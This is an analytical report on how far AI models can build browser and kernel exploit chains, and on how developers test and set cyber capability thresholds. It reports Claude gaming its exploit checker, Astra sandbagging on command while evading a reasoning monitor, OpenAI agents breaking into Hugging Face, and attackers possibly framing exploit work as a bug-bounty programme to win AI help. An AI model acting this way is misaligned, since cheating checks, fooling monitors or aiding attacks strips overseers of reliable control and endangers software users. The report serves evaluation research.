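Google has more direct evidence about state-backed groups. It saw one, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude that contained more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases and was intended to make the model examine code like an expert. This activity suggests large-scale research, but none of the exploitation work in the May report involved a full chain against a browser, phone or kernel.

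BlueMoon was a full chain that reached the Windows kernel and was used in real attacks, but the evidence that AI helped build it is weaker. Paganini (2026), in *Four Nation-State Actors Used the Same Chrome Zero-Day Exploit Kit*, quotes Proofpoint's admission that no single trace conclusively confirms AI-assisted development. Comments in the code read like a coding assistant's, with requests that testers send back the full log. The kit also mentions Google's v8CTF, but Proofpoint couldn't tell whether its makers developed the bugs for that programme or used its name to persuade an AI system that the work was legitimate.

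Even if AI did help, it probably didn't build the whole chain. Proofpoint found that the file containing the kernel exploit dated from 2025 and that the date didn't look forged, so the makers seem to have reused an older exploit. The remaining parts are the two V8 stages and the code that joined everything. AI could plausibly have done the V8 work, since GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had done comparable work from public fixes a month earlier. If the attackers used an AI company's model, that company might be able to confirm it by searching its logs for distinctive parts of the kit.

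The speed of the attack also suggests that AI may have helped. Mark Kelly of Proofpoint told The Record, in *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*, that attackers had rarely managed to turn a Chromium fix into a working exploit within the four weeks before users received it. He thinks AI may be making this easier. But a skilled team without AI could also have rushed, and Kelly attributes the kit's crude final step, which security software could easily detect, to haste.

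### Whether experts or beginners gain more

AI could make experts faster, or it could let people without their training do the same work. Wang and colleagues note that exploitation can lower the expertise an attacker needs. The reported cases offer some support for both possibilities, but most involve people who were already skilled.

Quang Luong, who found all five of Calif's bugs, had almost no background in browser research. His success is the best evidence in these cases that AI can replace specialist knowledge. But he worked with two colleagues in a team that understood exploitation, so it doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

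The Discord project is ambiguous for a similar reason. Hacktron predicts that anyone with patience and access to a model will eventually be able to break into unpatched software. Its researcher says he explained nothing about V8 to Claude, which suggests an amateur could have done his part. But Hacktron had been publishing exploits for apps like Discord since 2022, and it takes experience to recognise when an approach is hopeless and the model should be told to stop.

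AI apparently helped the criminals in Google's report get a zero-day, but they still lacked some of the skill to turn it into a successful campaign. According to SiliconANGLE, errors in how they implemented the exploit probably interfered with its use.

How much an AI helps experts and beginners may depend on how strong the model is. A weak model mostly helps people who can spot and repair its mistakes. A stronger one makes fewer mistakes, so beginners can use more of its work. The Decoder reports that Seunghyun Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read Mythos Preview's ExploitBench transcripts and concluded that the model worked like a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. Such a model gives an expert additional skilled help, but it may be a beginner's only source of exploit-writing skill.

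Which group gains more also depends on what one counts. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | People in the group | Extra people who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit experts | 30% | 70% | 500 | 200 |
| Good programmers with no exploit experience | 0% | 5% | 100,000 | 5,000 |

The experts gain 40 percentage points and the programmers only five, but the programmers account for 25 times as many new exploit builders. Most of them would never try, and some couldn't afford the model charges, but a study limited to experts would miss them all. Testers can add a group of good programmers, who are much easier to recruit, to the AI condition and repeat the study with each new generation of models. If the programmers' results approach those of the experts, the model has begun to replace expert skill as well as speed up expert work.

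## What a failed or missing test says about capability thresholds

AI developers have to decide how closely to guard a model before anyone has measured how much it helps experts or beginners. Some tie the decision to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Full-chain tests are slow and expensive, so a developer may rely on an easier test, such as whether the model can exploit a single bug in a program with few defences. The developer may then assume that a model that fails this test can't build a chain against a fully defended browser. That assumption looked sound for Anthropic's models in March 2026 but was out of date by April.

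### The argument from easier tasks

The argument depends on three premises. The easier task must be a step that every full chain requires. The testers must have elicited the model's best performance. And attackers must not have better tools, more expert help or a larger budget than the testers had. If any of these is false, a model can fail the easier test and still build a chain, or help someone else build one.

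Anthropic's Firefox test is the strongest case for the argument because the conditions favoured the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* how they then asked it to exploit the bugs it had reported. The target was a stripped-down version of the browser's JavaScript shell with no process sandbox. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file on the testers' machine and copy its contents to another file, neither of which the shell normally allows.

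A checking program reported to the model whether each exploit had worked. The testers had to repair this program several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit. A companion post, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), adds that the testers gave varied hints about which code to examine. About 350 runs cost roughly $4,000 and produced two exploits. Five other Claude models produced none.

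Two successes in 350 runs is a rate of 0.6 percent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 2 percent. The runs covered only one stage, with the bugs supplied and a major barrier removed. If a chain needed three stages this hard and every failure meant starting again, about one attempt in 5.4 million would succeed. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude wasn't yet writing full-chain exploits, which was a reasonable conclusion for Opus 4.6 working alone.

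### What changed in a month

On 7 April, 32 days later, Carlini and colleagues reported that they had repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more cases, it gained control of a processor register but did not produce a working exploit.

The post doesn't give the number of runs, so the increase from Opus 4.6's two exploits to Mythos Preview's 181 doesn't establish a ninetyfold improvement. If each run produced at most one result, Mythos Preview had at least 210 runs, so its success rate was at most 86 percent. With 350 runs, the rate would have been 52 percent. Mythos Preview would have needed more than 31,000 runs for its rate to be as low as Opus 4.6's, so it was almost certainly much better at the task, but these figures aren't enough to calculate how much better. The post also doesn't say whether the hints were the same.

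Like the first two, the 181 exploits ran without a process sandbox, so they weren't full chains. The evidence that Mythos Preview could build a chain came from a separate browser exploit that combined four bugs.

The March conclusion may have been right about Opus 4.6 but a poor guide to what Anthropic's next model could do. Carlini and colleagues describe their findings as the previous month's work, so Anthropic's staff were learning what Mythos Preview could do at about the time the March posts appeared. Ben Asher and colleagues had warned that the gap between finding bugs and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. A developer that cites a failed test should therefore name the exact model and the date. KEX-bench, for example, appeared in September 2026, but the models that failed it were already old.

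### When the easier task isn't a necessary step

Exploit benchmarks usually assign one bug per task, but an attacker can use any bug that works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on ExploitBench, the model failed to build a working exploit from one assigned V8 bug, but then recalled a different V8 vulnerability and used it to reach the test's end point, running native code.

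Average scores can mislead in the same way. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's later model for security work, scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym and Astra scored 42.4 percent. Both models failed more than half of these single-bug tasks, yet OpenAI gives both its highest cyber rating and says that Astra has built a browser chain. A model can fail most of the tasks and still build a chain, because many of ExploitGym's bugs may be impossible to exploit and a chain needs only one exploitable bug for each stage.

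Some exploit chains don't require memory corruption. At Pwn2Own Berlin, Orange Tsai escaped Edge's process sandbox with four logic bugs, so a model that failed every memory-corruption test might still find a similar chain.

A failed test is stronger evidence that a model can't build a full chain when it covers a step that is hard to avoid. If a model can't get any control over a JavaScript engine, whichever bug it chooses, it will struggle with most browser chains. But an expert could supply the missing stage, so the failure is evidence only about what the model can do alone.

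### When testers don't see the model's full ability

A model may fail a test because it refuses. OpenAI corrects for this in its biology tests by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a success. On one set of questions about laboratory skills, Astra scored 63 percent and experts scored 80 percent, but Astra's corrected score was 90 percent. OpenAI treats the corrected score as a cautious upper estimate. Testers could do the same with exploit tasks, although using a version of the model that doesn't refuse would be better.

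A model may also run out of time. In OpenAI's ExploitBench runs, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Runs in the Firefox test cost about $11 on average, whereas Astra's first browser chain took 29 hours, with up to 64 sub-agents available. A weaker model with that much time and help might have done better than Opus 4.6 in its short runs, so Ben Asher and colleagues rightly described their result as a floor.

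A model may also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this undetected by telling it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it would underperform by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

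A refusal, a short time limit or deliberate underperformance can make a capable model fail a test, but none of these can make an incapable model produce a working exploit. A success can still mislead if the model cheats the checker or has memorized a published exploit.

### When attackers have more than the testers had

Opus 4.6 could do more with a person's help. Working with Jaiswal, it got an exploit for PostHog's browser to run on his test machine, and an outside company used the model to exploit the FreeBSD bug. Neither was a full browser chain, but both went further than one would expect from its 0.6 percent success rate on Firefox.

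Attackers can also keep each stage once it works. At a 0.6 percent success rate, a stage takes 175 runs on average, so three stages of that difficulty would take 525 runs, or about $6,000 at the Firefox test's prices. A single attempt at all three would almost never succeed. This estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable bug for every stage, that a process-sandbox escape is no harder than a Firefox shell exploit, and that joining the stages costs nothing. All three assumptions favor the attacker, but the true cost could be many times higher and still be within a spyware company's budget.

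When a model runs only on its developers' own servers, they can limit requests, watch for suspicious ones and close accounts, so an attacker may never get to make all those runs. Developers lose that control if they publish the model for anyone to download or if someone steals it.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails 100 independent runs. At 95 percent confidence, the highest success rate still compatible with that result is the rate *p* at which 100 failures in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

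(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

The limit is therefore about 3 percent. For other large numbers of runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer as the full calculation.

A model with a true success rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of failing all 100 runs. An attacker who makes 1,000 runs with the same model can expect ten successes. The attacker can tell which exploits work by running them, so the 990 failed runs don't matter.

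The table shows how many failures it takes to justify stronger claims. The last column uses $1,597 per run, the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's Chrome exploit.

| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Successes in 1,000 runs at that rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 139 | $32,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 | $160,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10 | $478,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 | $4.8 million |

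Even the most expensive test in the table couldn't show that an attacker with 1,000 runs would fail.

These limits also assume that the runs are independent. Suppose a model can always exploit one bug in 20 and can never exploit the rest. If testers make 100 runs on 100 randomly chosen bugs, the model has less than a 1 percent chance of failing every time. If they choose ten bugs and try each ten times, the chance is 60 percent. When every run fails, they would report a limit of 3 percent for a model that succeeds on 5 percent of bugs. Success in the Firefox test may also have depended on the bug, since Ben Asher and colleagues thought the one in the exploit they analysed might have been unusually easy. A fault in the harness, such as a missing tool that the model needs, can also make every run fail for the same reason, so 1,000 failures would be no more informative than one.

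Five Claude models failed the Firefox test, but this can't establish that any one of them was worse than Opus 4.6. Ben Asher and colleagues don't say how many runs each model had. If it was 350, a model exactly as good as Opus 4.6 would still have had about a 13 percent chance of producing no exploits. The five failures together do suggest that Opus 4.6 was better than the other models as a group.

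### What the thresholds require

Even a perfect full-chain test wouldn't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, because developers define their thresholds in other terms.

OpenAI sets out its cyber thresholds in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

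Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses more on uplift. The criterion in its September 2025 version is whether a model helps enough with high-impact cyber attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, but they listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, with the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as one example. Developers revise these documents, so testers should quote the version in force on the day of the test.

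| Policy | Full chain required? | Autonomy required? | Many hardened targets required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical, by developing exploits | Not by name, though a hardened browser usually takes one | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical, by carrying out attacks | No | Yes, once it has a goal | Hardened, but with no number given |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift (2025) | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, cyber operations (2025) | No, only an example | No | No |

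A model could therefore fail every autonomous chain test and still cross Google DeepMind's level by making skilled attackers much faster. XBOW's work with Sol is the kind of evidence that would count toward that level, although one Chrome chain doesn't prove severe harm. Conversely, a model that built one Chrome chain by itself might not meet OpenAI's requirement of "many" systems. A model could also meet OpenAI's second condition without any memory corruption, for instance by finding a new way to exploit stolen passwords and badly configured servers.

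OpenAI's wording leaves open how many systems count as "many", which systems are "critical", and whether restarting a stuck run counts as human intervention. OpenAI's summary describes a Critical model as able to work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, criticized the High level, one below Critical, as vague. It also objected that the level depended on AI "automating" attacks, when AI might give people a massive boost before it automated anything. It said the Critical level "sounds extremely high", but OpenAI placed a model at that level less than a year and a half after publishing the 2025 version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

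Developers can restrict a model for reasons other than a capability threshold. In April, Anthropic announced that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's capabilities.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

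The most important evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, finished builds, ordinary research tools and web access. They supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and built a chain that ran code outside the process sandbox, the third end point on the ladder. This took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual defences. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. Without that check, OpenAI would have reported success against a weaker target than the browser people use. By asking, the experts let the model know that its work wasn't finished, but they helped it much less than the researchers at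 XBOW or Calif helped in their tests.

In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and took control of a hardened operating system's kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI's announcement on 1 September describes several vulnerabilities combined into a chain, but its system card two days later describes several discoveries and only one vulnerability in the finished exploit. Astra gained the same control either way, but the result is evidence that it can combine bugs only if the exploit used more than one. OpenAI doesn't report connecting the kernel exploit to the browser chain.

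These results are strong evidence of autonomy against hardened software, if OpenAI's account is accurate. They are weaker evidence about "many" systems. OpenAI mentions several tests of this kind but describes only two, and it doesn't say how many runs failed. Astra also had web access, so it may have found a recent public fix, as Sol did in one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI reported the bugs to the affected developers, who could tell whether a fix was already public.

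Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, contains 22 challenges in software that runs code, reads files or filters network traffic, and all but one of its vulnerabilities are zero-days. Astra solved ten challenges and Sol solved one. In Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Astra completed nine of ten long simulated attacks at least once, with an average success rate of 59 percent. The CyScenarioBench result is relevant to OpenAI's second condition, though a simulation is not necessarily a hardened target.

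Irregular's work also provides the best evidence against the rating. In its tests on real software, Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI's own experts had seen two. Test conditions may explain the difference: Irregular's tests had no internet access, while OpenAI's gave Astra web access and dozens of sub-agents. Irregular may also use "fully hardened" more strictly. Its result doesn't refute OpenAI's, because a success under one set of conditions outweighs a failure under another when the question is whether Astra can do something at all. But it suggests that Astra's ability was less broad or less reliable than the threshold's wording implies.

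Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench should carry little weight here, because the benchmark supplies known bugs and has no process sandbox.

OpenAI's reasons for rating GPT-5.6-Cyber High rather than Critical are harder to judge. Besides the engine-sandbox escape in V8, OpenAI reported on 10 August that the model had found a chain from an untrusted mobile app to higher privileges and more than 400 kernel vulnerabilities that could raise an attacker's privileges. The deciding factor may have been autonomy, because OpenAI describes its own researchers using the model to do this work. But it promised the full safety report for later, so readers couldn't check the reasoning at release.

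The successor, GPT-6 Cyber, crossed the threshold for a "Critical" cybersecurity rating. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Those numbers are large, but the kernel exploits cover only one system.

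OpenAI has commercial reasons both to avoid a Critical rating and to want one. A Critical rating delays a product and annoys customers, so a false alarm is expensive. But a Critical rating also advertises the model as the most capable of its kind.

### Not tested, tested and failed, or ruled out

A developer's statement that a model hasn't built a full chain can mean several things, and each supports a different claim.

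| Status | What happened | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Nobody ran a full-chain test, or a fault in the harness spoiled it | That it doesn't know whether the model can build a chain |
| Tested and failed | The model made a stated number of runs on a stated target without success | That the success rate under those conditions is probably below a calculated limit |
| Not ruled out | Easier tests or partial results came close to the threshold | That the model might have the ability, so stronger safeguards should apply for now |
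| Ruled out | The model failed by a wide margin at a step it couldn't avoid, with strong tools, no refusals and plenty of runs | That the model can't reach the threshold with a stated level of help and budget |

Developers should say publicly whether a model failed a test or was never tested. As far as outsiders know, Gemini's ability to build a Chrome exploit chain is untested. GPT-5.6 failed to build a full chain in OpenAI's evaluation. That failure is evidence that the model can't build one alone, but XBOW's team showed that it can help build one.

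Testers can realistically rule out an ability only for models far below the threshold. If a model can't trigger the bugs it receives, more runs are unlikely to produce a full chain. Opus 4.6 was too close to the threshold in March, since it had built two working exploits for one stage. Anthropic could fairly say that it had seen no full chains from the model, but not that an attacker with expert help and a larger budget would fail to build one.

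A claim that a model is below a threshold should also expire, because a better harness can improve the results without any change to the model. A new model needs its own test. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework accounts for this with early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold. For full chains, a model could trigger the alert by reliably escaping the engine sandbox or by finishing a chain with one stage supplied.

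### The case for classifying early, and what it costs

A developer can apply a threshold's safeguards before it has proof that a model has reached that threshold. OpenAI was doing this by December 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. One reason was how quickly scores on capture-the-flag exercises had risen, from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

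The main argument for acting early is that missing a dangerous capability does much more harm than a false alarm. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much damage as applying safeguards to a harmless one, and the safeguards would prevent all of that damage. The safeguards are then worth applying if the model has more than a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. The ratio is invented, but if a model can already build individual stages of an exploit chain, a few failed runs can rarely lower the chance to 2 percent.

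A model can do damage during training and testing, before the developer has finished measuring it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After its 7 August announcement, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted the model more strongly, monitored its reasoning and actions, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. If OpenAI had waited for its final decision, Astra would have been in use inside the company for another 25 days without these protections.

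The precautions had considerable drawbacks. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. Astra's safeguards can also stop users' legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and work unrelated to security, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026).

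Defenders may lose the most from restricted access. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, so most people who could have used it to find and fix bugs had to wait. The delay is especially harmful if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber, with proposed fixes, which suggests how much defenders could lose by waiting.

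If a developer raises the alarm for every model, outsiders will also stop paying attention. The developer can limit this by making an early classification temporary. It would apply the stronger safeguards at once, publish what it still doesn't know, and commit to a date for the full-chain test that could lower the rating. If it hasn't run the test by then, the safeguards should stay.
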